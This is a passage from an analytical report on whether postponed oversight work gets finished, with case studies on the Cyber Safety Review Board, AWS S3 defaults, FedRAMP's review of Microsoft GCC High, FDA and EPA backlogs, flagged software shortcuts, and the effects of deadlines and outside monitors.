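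The administration kept the executive order that had created the Board, so it could have appointed new members at any time. It had not done so by September 2025, when Jeff Greene argued in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025) that the Board should be brought back. Greene had led the team that drafted the order and was later a member of the Board. In the terms used for Coinbase and Facebook, the dismissals were a reversal, and the telecommunications review became a cancelled check.

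Greene also thought the Board had been badly designed in some ways. It could not force a company to cooperate, and the Microsoft review went well partly because Microsoft chose to help. Some victims of the telecommunications break-ins feared that anything they told CISA during an emergency would reach the Board. Greene thought the Board should not start a review while an attack was still under way, and that one of its first three subjects was a poor choice.

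The Cyber Safety Review Board was loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Between accidents, that agency's staff track whether its recommendations are carried out. To address another weakness in the Cyber Safety Review Board, Greene suggested that its staff do similar work. Someone other than Microsoft would then have had the job of following Microsoft's progress on its repairs.

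Members of Congress have since proposed replacements. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a five-member board to investigate attacks by AI agents on federal systems and critical infrastructure. The new board could subpoena witnesses, which the old Board could not, but it would not assign legal fault (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

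### Amazon's safer storage

Customers of S3, the storage service run by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, keep their files in containers called buckets. New buckets have always been private, but owners can make them public, and some did so by mistake. In 2018 AWS added an optional setting called Block Public Access, which overrides any rule that would make a bucket public.

By December 2022, the setting was already the default for buckets created by hand on AWS's website, but not for those that many companies create automatically with their own programs. That month, AWS announced in its *Heads-Up* that it would extend the default to every new bucket. AWS (2023) confirmed on 28 April 2023 that the change had reached all its regions.

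The change covered only new buckets. A bucket that a customer had accidentally opened in 2016 stayed open unless the customer closed it. This is a clear case of missing security being added to new systems only. AWS had long recommended the safer setting but did not apply it to existing buckets, where data might already be exposed. More than four years also passed between the tool's release and the full default, and the number of unprotected buckets could keep growing during that time.

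AWS chose the default setting for who can open a bucket, and it knew that many customers would never change it. That weakens any claim AWS might make that it put nothing off, even though customers are responsible for deciding who can open each bucket and are usually the ones who promised to keep people's data private.

AWS also had a good reason to leave old buckets alone. Some are public on purpose, such as those that hold a website's images. AWS cannot easily tell these from ones made public by mistake, and closing them all overnight would have broken many sites. Someone who wants a new bucket to be public finds out immediately that it is blocked and can remove the block. For old buckets, there were gentler options, such as asking the owner of each public bucket to confirm by a certain date that it should stay public. Microsoft had an easier job when it cut off public access to its own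 resources, because it could ask its own staff what each resource was for.

Neither of AWS's notices gives the number of older buckets or how many of them were open to the public, so they provide no baseline for measuring what remained exposed. The percentage of buckets exposed could also fall without any older bucket being secured. If a company has 1,000 buckets, 20 of them public by mistake, and creates 1,000 more that all block public access, the share exposed drops from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A useful count would cover only buckets created before April 2023 and separate those public by mistake from those public on purpose. Outsiders can scan for open buckets, but they can only guess which ones the owners meant to leave open.

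### How GCC High won approval

In both of these cases the provider decided what to repair. The US government also has its own check on cloud services, a programme called FedRAMP, created in 2011 to vet each product once for all federal agencies. The small FedRAMP team could not keep up with demand, so many agencies reviewed products themselves using FedRAMP's standards. The rules let them start using a product while FedRAMP's own review was under way.

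The Justice Department did this in early 2020 with GCC High, a set of Microsoft services for highly sensitive government data. The product reached FedRAMP that April. In March 2026, ProPublica published an investigation into what happened next, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

FedRAMP requires providers to encrypt data as it travels between servers. The reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where this happened in each service. Microsoft said that was too difficult, so the reviewers asked for the email service alone. Some months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its general encryption strategy that left out where data was encrypted and decrypted along the way. Members of the review team said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

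After three years, 18 technical sessions and 480 hours of review, FedRAMP still did not have the diagrams. In the summer of 2023 the White House asked it for a briefing on the Chinese email theft, which had affected GCC, a cheaper Microsoft product that FedRAMP had already authorised. Brian Conrad, the interim director, came away from the call believing he had support for standing firm. In October he ended the review and told Microsoft that it would have to start again if it still wanted approval.

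By then the Justice Department had been using GCC High for more than three years and could not easily stop. At a meeting that December, its chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with Microsoft and criticised FedRAMP's work. Other agencies and defence contractors had also adopted the product, and some of the contractors worried that they would be breaking the Pentagon's rules if FedRAMP rejected it.

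A new director restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a new team. The team set aside the argument about diagrams and looked at other evidence. It reviewed only two of the product's many services but found fundamental problems, including with how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft's repair programme was about a year old by then, so the finding is useful outside evidence to weigh against the company's progress reports.

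FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024. In its summary, it explained that a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using" the product. It attached conditions for further oversight and, in a cover report, warned agencies of unknown risks.

Microsoft disputes much of this. It says that it provided comprehensive documentation, that the product meets the requirements, and that FedRAMP never shared the team's harshest findings with the company. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, admitted that its drawings always lacked something but blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for them. He also argued that the outside assessors FedRAMP accredits were responsible for judging the product's security, and that FedRAMP should have taken any complaints to them.

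Those assessors are paid by the companies they assess. A former reviewer said the two firms Microsoft hired, Coalfire and Kratos, had told FedRAMP privately that they could not get the information they needed. Kratos says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire declined to respond. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, said the programme had made significant reforms since 2020 but did not answer questions about GCC High.

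The missing diagrams do not prove that encryption was missing, and nothing in ProPublica's account shows that anyone has stolen data from GCC High. Justice Department officials also considered the cloud an improvement on the old government data centres. With so many agencies depending on the product, approval with conditions may have been the best choice left in December 2024. The earlier decision to let agencies deploy first did more harm, because every year of delay made a refusal more disruptive.

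The result is hard to classify. It is partly a cancellation, because FedRAMP waived its demand for the diagrams. But it also resembles repayment in form only, because an agency that sees only the authorisation could easily assume that the reviewers had finished their work and were satisfied.

Getting answers to the remaining questions depends on the conditions FedRAMP attached, which Microsoft says it has met. The Trump administration has cut the programme back to about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Its purpose has also narrowed. In 2024 the White House said in a memo that FedRAMP must be able to conduct rigorous reviews, but the General Services Administration told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide for themselves, which many lack the staff to do.

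In 2025, five years after approving GCC High, Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain its government systems, including that product. The department barred foreigners from such work. Microsoft says it told officials about its foreign engineers before 2020, but acknowledges that the written security plan did not mention them. The company has since ended the practice.

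## How often is deferred review finished where every case is counted?

Coinbase, Monzo and Microsoft are in the public record because something went wrong, so their cases cannot show how often companies finish postponed reviews. Suppose 1,000 companies postpone a check, 900 of them later do it without telling anyone, and regulators catch 20 of the other 100. Someone who studied only those 20 would conclude that companies never catch up, when nine in ten did. Enforcement cases can also overstate completion, because a regulator that catches a company usually makes it do the missing work. Companies named in enforcement notices may therefore end up doing more of it than similar companies that nobody investigated.

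To calculate how often deferred checks are finished, someone has to list every check outstanding on a given date and follow each one until it is finished or dropped. US agencies have done this for medicines and pesticides and, much less completely, for industrial chemicals. Researchers have done it for shortcuts in software. These programmes are not a random sample, because an agency that has to publish a list and report on it is probably more likely to finish the work than one that never made a list.

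### Drugs approved before 1962

From 1938, companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it in the United States, but they usually did not have to show that it worked. In October 1962 Congress began to require substantial evidence of effectiveness for new drugs. The rule also covered drugs the FDA had already approved, but Congress gave their makers a two-year grace period.

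The review had not started when the two years ended. The FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences in 1966 to assess the evidence, and 30 panels of six experts worked on it until 1969. They covered about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, and found only 12 per cent of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed.

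The FDA then had to turn the panels' ratings into decisions. It gave makers of "probably effective" drugs 12 months to supply better evidence and makers of "possibly effective" drugs six months, and sales continued in the meantime. In 1970 the FDA's commissioner told a federal court that the agency would publish its findings on all the panels' reports by July 1971. In February 1972 it still had not evaluated 814 of the 2,824 reports.

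In August 1972, the court ruled against the FDA in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman*. The makers of many drugs had not requested a hearing within the 30 days allowed, but the FDA had still not withdrawn its approval of those drugs. The judge objected that the agency was extending the grace period "far beyond that envisioned by the statute" and concluded that the court should set a deadline.

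By 1984 the FDA had completed 98 per cent of its review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962. It found that about one-third of the drugs were ineffective, so patients had spent years paying for them and perhaps going without better treatment.

The last 2 per cent of the FDA's Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI) review has taken more than twice as long as the rest. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) compares two FDA lists of unfinished cases, which had 17 entries in 2006 and 12 in 2016. It also reproduces the FDA's answers to a congressional committee. Just under 250 product codes on the market in 2016 contained ingredients from the open cases, and the FDA had approved only about 50 of those products. The FDA issued its most recent final decision on 27 May 2026, on tablets that combine oestrogen and androgen. Its *Drug Efficacy Study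 Implementation (DESI)* page still lists five open proceedings, including one on amphetamines. The grace period ended more than 61 years ago, but companies may keep selling the drugs in these proceedings until the FDA decides.

The count of 3,400 also understates how many products the findings applied to. The FDA estimated that for every product it had approved as safe, five identical or similar ones were on sale and subject to the same findings, which would add about 17,000 products. The 98 per cent figure does not show how many of these left the market when they should have.

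Most medicines sold without a prescription went into a separate review, which started in 1972. The National Academy had examined 420 of them and found only a quarter effective. Hundreds of thousands of such products were on sale, so the FDA decided to review their active ingredients, which were far fewer. Even so, a federal appeals court wrote in *Cutler v. Hayes* (1987) that the review had "progressed sluggishly at best", with most of the final rules still to come. The FDA generally took no action against safe but useless remedies until it had issued the final rule for that type of medicine. The court accepted this as a reasonable use of limited resources, because wasting money on a useless remedy is less serious than dying from a dangerous one. But it told the lower court to reconsider whether the delay was unlawful.

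### Studies promised after approval

The FDA now often approves a drug on condition that its maker carries out more studies, for example to investigate a possible side effect or test the drug in children. Companies also agree to some studies voluntarily. In September 2007 Congress ordered the agency to review every such study then open, and to repeat the review each year. The FDA has therefore followed the same 1,636 studies for 17 years.

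The FDA's records were poor at first. Its initial review could not establish the status of 69 studies, including 30 that nobody had entered in the database. By the second review, in March 2010, companies had fulfilled 31 per cent of the postmarketing obligations in the backlog. *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* shows in its two tables that they had fulfilled 70 per cent by the end of 2017 and 73 per cent by the end of 2024.

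The FDA gives a better figure in its own summary, where it counts 98 per cent of the studies as closed. These include 1,194 that companies fulfilled, meaning that the FDA accepted a final report, and 408 from which it released them. It releases a company when a study is no longer feasible, would no longer be useful, or concerns a drug whose application the company has withdrawn. The FDA therefore cancelled a quarter of the obligations, and 34 studies were still open.

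Some cancellations are harmless, since nobody needs a safety study of a drug that is no longer sold. But delay can also make a study infeasible. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, which covers the year to September 2024, mentions that it is difficult to recruit patients for trials of a drug already on the market. Patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive something else.

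A list of everything open on one day also contains too many slow studies, because companies have already finished the quick ones. Following the studies required in a single year avoids this problem. The FDA required 316 studies in its 2018 fiscal year. By September 2024, companies had fulfilled 35 per cent of them and the FDA had released companies from another 20 per cent, while 24 per cent were behind schedule. The rest had not reached their deadlines or were waiting for the FDA to review a final report.

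Companies did better with the 100 studies they agreed to voluntarily that year, fulfilling 69 and being released from 13. This is not good evidence that voluntary commitments work better than requirements, because the two groups contain different kinds of study. For instance, required trials in children often cannot start until researchers have more results from adults.

Those paediatric trials are most often late. In September 2024, 41 per cent of the open ones were off schedule, compared with 25 per cent of required safety studies. The true paediatric figure is probably higher, because the FDA treats an extended deadline for these trials as the original one. Companies also failed to submit 13 per cent of the 750 annual progress reports due that year, so the agency had incomplete information.

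Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because the FDA removes a study from its public database a year after closing it. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, which covers drugs approved from 2011 to 2023, relied partly on archived copies of the database. It also counted a study as complete when the company submitted a report, whereas the FDA waits until it has accepted the report, so the two completion rates can differ even when they are based on the same records.

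### Confirmatory trials under accelerated approval

The FDA can grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on an early sign of success, such as shrinking tumours. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit, for example by living longer. The FDA officially permits this deferral, and there is a strong case for it, since people with a fatal cancer may die before the final results arrive.

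The trials are often late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* examined 177 trials required for drugs approved between January 2012 and July 2021. By September 2021, companies had finished or were due to have finished 100 of them, and 54 of those 100 were late, according to HCPLive. The 54 include both trials that finished after the agreed date and trials that were overdue and still unfinished, so 54 is not a count of abandoned trials.

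The clearest count of completed reviews covers 46 cancer treatments that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, 29 had gained regular approval, 10 had lost or given up their approval, and seven were unresolved. But only 20 of the 46 had shown in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life, a finding Fierce Pharma reported in *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit*. So at least nine of the 29 gained regular approval without such proof. The FDA can accept other measures, such as how long a cancer takes to grow again, but those are much less useful to patients.

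The record is similar for drugs that the FDA has designated "breakthrough therapies" because early evidence suggests they are much better than existing treatments. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* found 52 accelerated approvals in this group. By January 2024, companies had fulfilled 26 of the 52 obligations to confirm that the treatment worked, and the FDA had released companies from six others. The 26 took a median of 27.6 months to fulfill. Several of the other obligations were too recent for anyone to expect results.

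Other studies appear to give higher completion rates because they leave out unfinished cases. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* reports that 102 of 133 cancer approvals became regular and 31 ended in withdrawal. The researchers included only approvals that had reached one of these outcomes, and *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* is limited in the same way. That is reasonable for studying what sort of drug succeeds, but neither sample can be used to measure how often companies finish their trials.

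Harm done before a review is finished can be permanent. In 2023 the FDA approved Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy that costs $3.2 million per patient. Several children died after treatment, which raised questions about the therapy's safety and efficacy, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) by ICER, an American institute that assesses the value of medicines. Children who have already received a gene therapy cannot stop taking it, even if the FDA stops future sales.

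In 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The agency's cancer data had suggested that this would help. Drugs whose trials were already running took an average of three years to gain regular approval, compared with 4.9 years when the trial started afterwards, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) reports the same pattern in a later study. Part of the difference arises because a trial that has already run for two years has two years less to go. Patients still benefit from the shorter wait, because they spend less time taking a drug that nobody has confirmed to work.

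The FDA has used its new powers. In February 2024 it withdrew approval of Pepaxto, a treatment for multiple myeloma, under the amended law. The next month it rejected two applications from the drug company Regeneron because the confirmatory trials had not progressed far enough. It is too early to calculate a completion rate, because many trials for drugs approved since 2022 are not yet due. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2023, but most of that period came before the law.

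The stricter rules may also discourage use of the accelerated pathway. RAPS reported in 2026 that Shkabari and colleagues, who studied 385 cancer drug approvals between 2006 and 2025, were concerned that the pathway had become underused. Approvals based on tumour response and on trials without a comparison group were becoming more common. If the FDA gives regular approval on such evidence, the company is not automatically required to run a confirmatory trial. The completion rate for accelerated approvals could then rise while patients know less about the drugs they take.

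### Pesticide limits

US law limits how much of each pesticide may remain on each food. In August 1996 Congress adopted a stricter safety standard and ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reassess all 9,721 existing limits. The agency had to finish 33 per cent within three years, 66 per cent within six, and the rest by 3 August 2006.

The EPA came very close, completing 9,637 reassessments, or 99.1 per cent, by August 2006, a figure the Congressional Research Service (2007) also gives. The other 84 took 13 more months. The last decisions had to wait for a joint assessment of a family of pesticides, according to the EPA's *Tolerance Reassessment*.

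The EPA recommended revoking or changing almost half of the first 9,637 limits it reviewed. It recommended revoking 3,200 and changing 1,200, and confirmed that the other 5,237 were safe. Some of the limits it recommended revoking may no longer have been needed because farmers had stopped using the pesticide on that crop.

However, a count of decisions gives every limit equal weight. In August 2002 the EPA announced that it had met the 66 per cent deadline. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had sued over the reviews, replied that the agency had failed to act on the most toxic pesticides (ENS, 2002). An agency with a percentage target can meet it by doing the easy cases first. If a third of the limits account for most of the danger, finishing the other two-thirds leaves most of that danger in place.

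The EPA's treatment of the insecticide chlorpyrifos also raises doubts about how final its decisions were. The limits on chlorpyrifos were among those it had to reassess by 2006. A 2007 petition challenged them, and in 2015 the agency itself proposed revoking them all. In 2016 it said it could not determine whether they were safe. It nevertheless denied the petition in 2017, after a court had set a deadline, and rejected all objections in 2019. According to Schade's legal analysis of the dispute, a federal appeals court considered the 2019 decision an attempt to put the question off until another review, expected around 2022. Scientists may have learned more about chlorpyrifos after 2006, so the case does not prove that the original reassessment was careless. But the 100 per cent completion rate includes limits that the EPA could not confirm were safe ten years later.

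### Chemicals already on the market in 1976

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers most industrial chemicals in the United States, required companies to notify the EPA before making a new chemical. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the agency began its reviews. Companies could go on selling these unless the EPA acted, and the law set no deadline for reviewing them.

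By 1994 the EPA had reviewed the risks of about 2 per cent of these chemicals, or roughly 1,240, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. By 2006 the EPA had required companies to test fewer than 200 of them, according to *Chemical Regulation*, GAO's testimony to a Senate committee (Stephenson, 2006).

Restrictions were even rarer. In 1994 GAO counted five existing chemicals that the EPA had regulated because they posed an unreasonable risk. The count was still five in 2009 and in GAO's *Chemical Regulation* in 2013. One of the five was asbestos, and a court had reversed that rule.

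Later oversight seems to have covered only new chemicals, and even these got a fairly weak check. GAO reported in 2005 that the law did not generally require companies to test new chemicals before submitting them, and that companies usually did not do so voluntarily. The EPA therefore had to predict toxicity from chemicals with similar molecules.

Two per cent may be an unfair measure, since many of the 62,000 chemicals were probably harmless or no longer in production, and nobody had promised to review them all. But without data the EPA could not tell which ones it could safely ignore, and the law put most of the burden of obtaining data on the agency.

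Congress rewrote the law in 2016, setting deadlines for individual chemicals but none for the list as a whole. The EPA had to have at least 20 high-priority chemicals under evaluation by the end of 2019, and it normally has three years to evaluate each. At that minimum pace it would finish about seven a year, so evaluating even 1,000 of the old chemicals would take roughly 150 years.

### Shortcuts that programmers flagged themselves

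Programmers often leave a note such as "TODO" or "FIXME" beside code they know is unsatisfactory. Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt, and they can search a project's history to see when each note appeared and whether it later went away. These histories show how much postponed work gets done without a regulator or deadline. The notes differ from oversight obligations because usually only the programmer has asked for the work.

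*Evidence is All We Need* (Chowdhury, Kidwai and Asaduzzaman, 2024) tracked 774,051 methods (small self-contained blocks of code) in 49 open-source Java projects. About 4 per cent contained a flagged shortcut. Among methods at least two years old, a limit set to give programmers time to act, more than 61 per cent of the shortcuts never disappeared. Of those that did disappear, 60 per cent took at least 100 days and 20 per cent took more than 1,000.

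Scientific software has a similar record. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026) reports that programmers in nine projects removed an average of 37.8 per cent of their flagged shortcuts, after an average of 690 days. The rate ranged from 15 to 59 per cent across the projects.

Earlier studies mostly found higher removal rates, including 57 per cent across 159 projects and between 41 and 91 per cent in another five. One reason may be that they counted a shortcut as removed even when a programmer had only renamed or moved the file or method containing it. Chowdhury and colleagues used software that follows a method to its new location. Later papers also give different removal rates for the first study of the subject, with 26 to 64 per cent in *FIXME* (2022) and 40 to 75 per cent in the paper on scientific software.

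A missing note doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem. *FIXME* cites earlier work in which 20 to 50 per cent of removals were accidental, happening when programmers deleted a whole section of code. If the same were true of the 49 Java projects, programmers would have deliberately dealt with only about 20 to 31 per cent of their flagged shortcuts. Deleting the code removes the shortcut, but the programmer may have replaced it with something equally hasty. There is little evidence on whether programmers test the repairs they make, according to *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?* (2026).

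The unrepaired shortcuts probably do some harm. On the broadest measure in the Java study, programmers later changed 40 per cent of the flagged methods while fixing bugs, compared with 21 per cent of the others. The flagged methods were also longer and more complicated, which could explain some of the difference.

### Comparing the rates

| Programme | Number owed | Deadline | Result | What counts as done | Test of quality |
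|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved 1938–62 | About 3,400 | October 1964 | 98% by 1984; five proceedings open in 2026 | Final FDA decision on whether the drug works | Outside experts rated the evidence first |
| Post-approval studies open in September 2007 | 1,636 | Different for each | End of 2024: 73% fulfilled, 25% released, 2% open | FDA accepts the final report | FDA's own review |
| Post-approval studies required in fiscal year 2018 | 316 | Different for each | September 2024: 35% fulfilled, 20% released, 44% open | FDA accepts the final report | FDA's own review |
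| Cancer treatments given accelerated approval 2013–17 | 46 | Different for each | After a median of 6.3 years: 63% regular approval, 22% withdrawn, 15% open | Regular approval or withdrawal | Researchers found proof of longer or better life for 43% |
| Breakthrough therapies given accelerated approval | 52 | Different for each | January 2024: 50% fulfilled, 12% released, 38% open | FDA accepts the final report | FDA's own review |
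| Pesticide limits | 9,721 | August 2006 | 99.1% on time; 100% by September 2007 | EPA decides to keep, change or revoke the limit | No general test; a court examined the later chlorpyrifos decisions |
| Industrial chemicals already in commerce | About 62,000 | None | About 2% by 1994 | EPA reviews the risks | None found |
| Flagged shortcuts, 49 Java projects | Up to 33,711 methods | None | About 39% | The note disappears | None |
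| Flagged shortcuts, nine scientific projects | 18,953 notes | None | 38% | The note disappears | None |

Completion rates range from 2 to 100 per cent, so an average would not be useful, and the definitions of "done" differ too much for a strict ranking. The EPA could finish a pesticide case by reading the evidence and making a decision, while a drug company may have to recruit hundreds of patients and wait years to see how long they live. The EPA's count also includes revocations it had only recommended, so a limit could be counted as "done" while still in force.

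For most of these programmes, nobody seems to have re-examined a sample of finished cases, as auditors did with Coinbase's alerts. When researchers examined the cancer approvals, they found proof of longer or better life in only 43 per cent of cases, although 85 per cent had been resolved.

The late FDA and EPA reviews also found problems far more often than Coinbase's did. Coinbase Europe reported about one in 11,000 of the transactions it rechecked, whereas the FDA judged about one in three of the old drugs ineffective and the EPA changed or revoked nearly half of the pesticide limits. One reason is that most of the old drugs had never had to be shown to work. Each failure also affected more people, since a single ineffective drug could have thousands of users. The idea that most skipped checks would have found nothing fits individual payments much better than whole products.

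## What separates the obligations that were met from those that were not?

The EPA finished reassessing its old pesticide limits in 11 years, but after 18 years it had reviewed only about 2 per cent of the industrial chemicals already on the market. The same agency did both jobs, so differences between agencies cannot explain the gap. Congress set deadlines only for the pesticides, but the EPA also lacked data on many of the industrial chemicals, so even this unusually close comparison cannot show how much the deadlines mattered.

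The table compares a dozen cases on seven conditions that might matter. "Counted" means someone kept a tally of the work. An outside deadline is one set by a law, court or regulator. "Growth limited" means someone outside restricted expansion until the work was complete. "No" means only that there is no published sign of the condition, and "partly" is often a judgement that others might make differently.

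| Case | Counted | Outside deadline | Growth limited | Outside check of quality | Known method | Covers what is already in use | Disaster or scandal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase's alerts, New York | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | In form only at first, then a first-level re-review |
| Coinbase Europe's transactions | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Apparently full, but years late |
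| Monzo's customer checks | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Largely full, after seven years |
| Facebook's moderation in Myanmar | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | More reviewers, but old posts stayed up |
| Facebook's first privacy order | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | In form only, if the regulator's allegations are right |
| Microsoft's cloud security | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signing keys fixed; 3 of 28 objectives reached |
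| Amazon's S3 storage | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | New systems only |
| GCC High's encryption review | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Reviewers waived their main demand |
| US drugs approved 1938–62 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | 98% decided, 20 years late |
| US post-approval studies open in 2007 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 73% fulfilled, 25% released |
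| US pesticide limits | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | All decided, 99% on time |
| US industrial chemicals | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | About 2% reviewed by 1994 |

The postponed work came closest to completion at Coinbase Europe and Monzo, and for the old drugs, the post-approval studies and the pesticide limits. In all five cases, someone counted how much work there was, people already knew how to do it, and it covered what was already in use.

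### Counting the work and setting a date

The work was not completed in any of the cases where the backlog went uncounted. This is partly circular, because nobody can show that a backlog is gone without first counting it. A count is also not enough by itself. The EPA knew roughly how many chemicals there were and still took no action on most of them. Coinbase reported clearing its New York backlog even though many of the reviews were faulty.

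Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that deadlines make US federal agencies act sooner, but only modestly. On their averages, as given by Wu (2025) in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, a deadline sped up a new rule by about 100 days, but agencies still finished 386 days late, or 508 days late for significant rules. Wu also cites an audit which found that the EPA had missed its deadline for 256 of 338 actions required under the Clean Air Act.

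A deadline makes delay much easier to challenge in court. Without one, judges must decide whether an agency has taken unreasonably long, and they usually defer to the agency. Even when an agency has missed a deadline, a judge can order it to act but cannot write the rule for it.

Meeting a deadline can also harm other work. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies with a deadline were more likely to issue a rule first and take public comments afterwards. They also argue that deadlines draw staff away from tasks without deadlines. Coinbase similarly put other regulatory problems ahead of its Irish transactions.

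Deadlines may also lead to worse decisions. Since the 1990s the FDA has had deadlines for reviewing new drugs, currently six months for the most important ones and ten for most others. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then later had more safety problems, including withdrawals and severe warnings. This may be partly because difficult drugs take longer to review and are also more likely to cause problems. Carpenter and colleagues compared similar drugs, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

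The FDA disputed an earlier version of the finding. Its own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among these drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. The researchers rechecked their results and stood by them.

The timing of drug approvals supports the view that deadline pressure contributes to safety problems. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) reports that about 20 per cent of approvals come in December, whereas an even spread would put about 8 per cent in each month. The drugs approved in December also had worse safety records. There is no obvious reason for difficult drugs to cluster in that month, but officials may well want to finish pending work before the holidays.

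The pesticide deadlines worked unusually well, perhaps because the interim targets would have exposed a delay early. Congress had needed several attempts with an earlier programme to re-register 700 pesticide substances. In 1988 it gave the EPA ten years to finish, and it later added further deadlines, and fees to help pay for the work.

### Making delay expensive

A company that cannot grow until it finishes a check has a strong reason to finish it, but there is little direct evidence of how well this works because none of the twelve cases involved a complete halt. Monzo came closest, with a ban on new high-risk customers, which it repeatedly broke. It finished its repairs before the regulator lifted the ban, but an independent reviewer was also checking its work, so it is hard to tell whether the ban or the reviewer mattered more. Agencies could keep adopting GCC High during its review,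 which made it harder to refuse.

Congress has occasionally attached an automatic consequence, known as a hammer, to a deadline. Under a 1984 law on hazardous waste, certain methods of disposal would become illegal if the EPA did not issue rules on them in time. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the FDA's draft rules would become final if it missed its deadline. A hammer takes effect without a lawsuit. The waste law also gave companies that used those methods a reason to want the rules finished, whereas a company that dislikes a rule normally gains from delay.

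Hammers are hard to design. Wu points out that legislators must choose the penalty in advance, although they often delegate a subject because they cannot settle the details themselves. A hammer can also push a short-staffed agency into neglecting its other duties. Wu suggests sometimes offering a reward instead, such as less scrutiny in court for agencies that meet their deadlines. That could help a willing but overstretched agency, though it would also weaken a protection against bad decisions.

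### Who checks the finished work

Some of the best evidence on outside checking comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants there. Half kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some of their readings rechecked.

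Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true levels were usually higher. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds and reviews evaluations of development programmes. The plants also cut their pollution. The researchers chose at random which plants got the new system, so other differences between plants are unlikely to explain the result. But they changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show whether the random assignment of auditors, the fee or the rechecking mattered most.

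The same conflict of interest existed in two of the twelve cases. Facebook paid the firm that found its privacy controls effective, and Microsoft paid the assessors of GCC High. But Coinbase also paid the auditors who exposed poor reviews by its contractors, so payment by the company does not always make an assessment unreliable. By then, Coinbase already knew there was a problem and needed to know how bad it was.

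Oversight may also stop working when the monitor leaves. US prosecutors sometimes agree not to prosecute a company if it makes reforms, and may require it to accept an outside monitor. Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind*, studied 193 of these agreements with listed companies from 2001 to 2019, about a third of which required a monitor. They compared how violations changed at companies with and without one. Companies with a monitor committed 18 to 25 per cent fewer violations while the monitor was there, or about 8 to 12 fewer each. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

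Prosecutors tend to impose monitors after more serious offences, which could distort the comparison. Gallo and colleagues got similar results when they matched companies with similar agreements. They also found no drop in environmental inspections at monitored companies, which makes it less likely that regulators were leaving them alone.

Monitoring cost roughly 2 per cent of a company's net income, and monitored companies became less innovative, judging by their patents. Improvements in attitudes to compliance tended to last longer when monitorships were longer and when monitors had done similar work before. But Gallo and colleagues measured those attitudes from what executives said on calls with investors, which may be a poor guide to how their staff behave.

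These findings concern new violations rather than old backlogs. A bank that has verified its old customers would not have to repeat that work after the monitor left, but a new backlog of alerts could build up if its compliance slipped again.

*Crime and Punishment*, a study of corporate prosecutions, finds that companies that settled without a conviction were less likely than those that pleaded guilty to face later punishment for crimes or accounting misconduct, but more likely to commit regulatory violations. Prosecutors choose which companies to offer a settlement, so the differences may partly reflect those choices.

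### Whether anyone knows how to do the check

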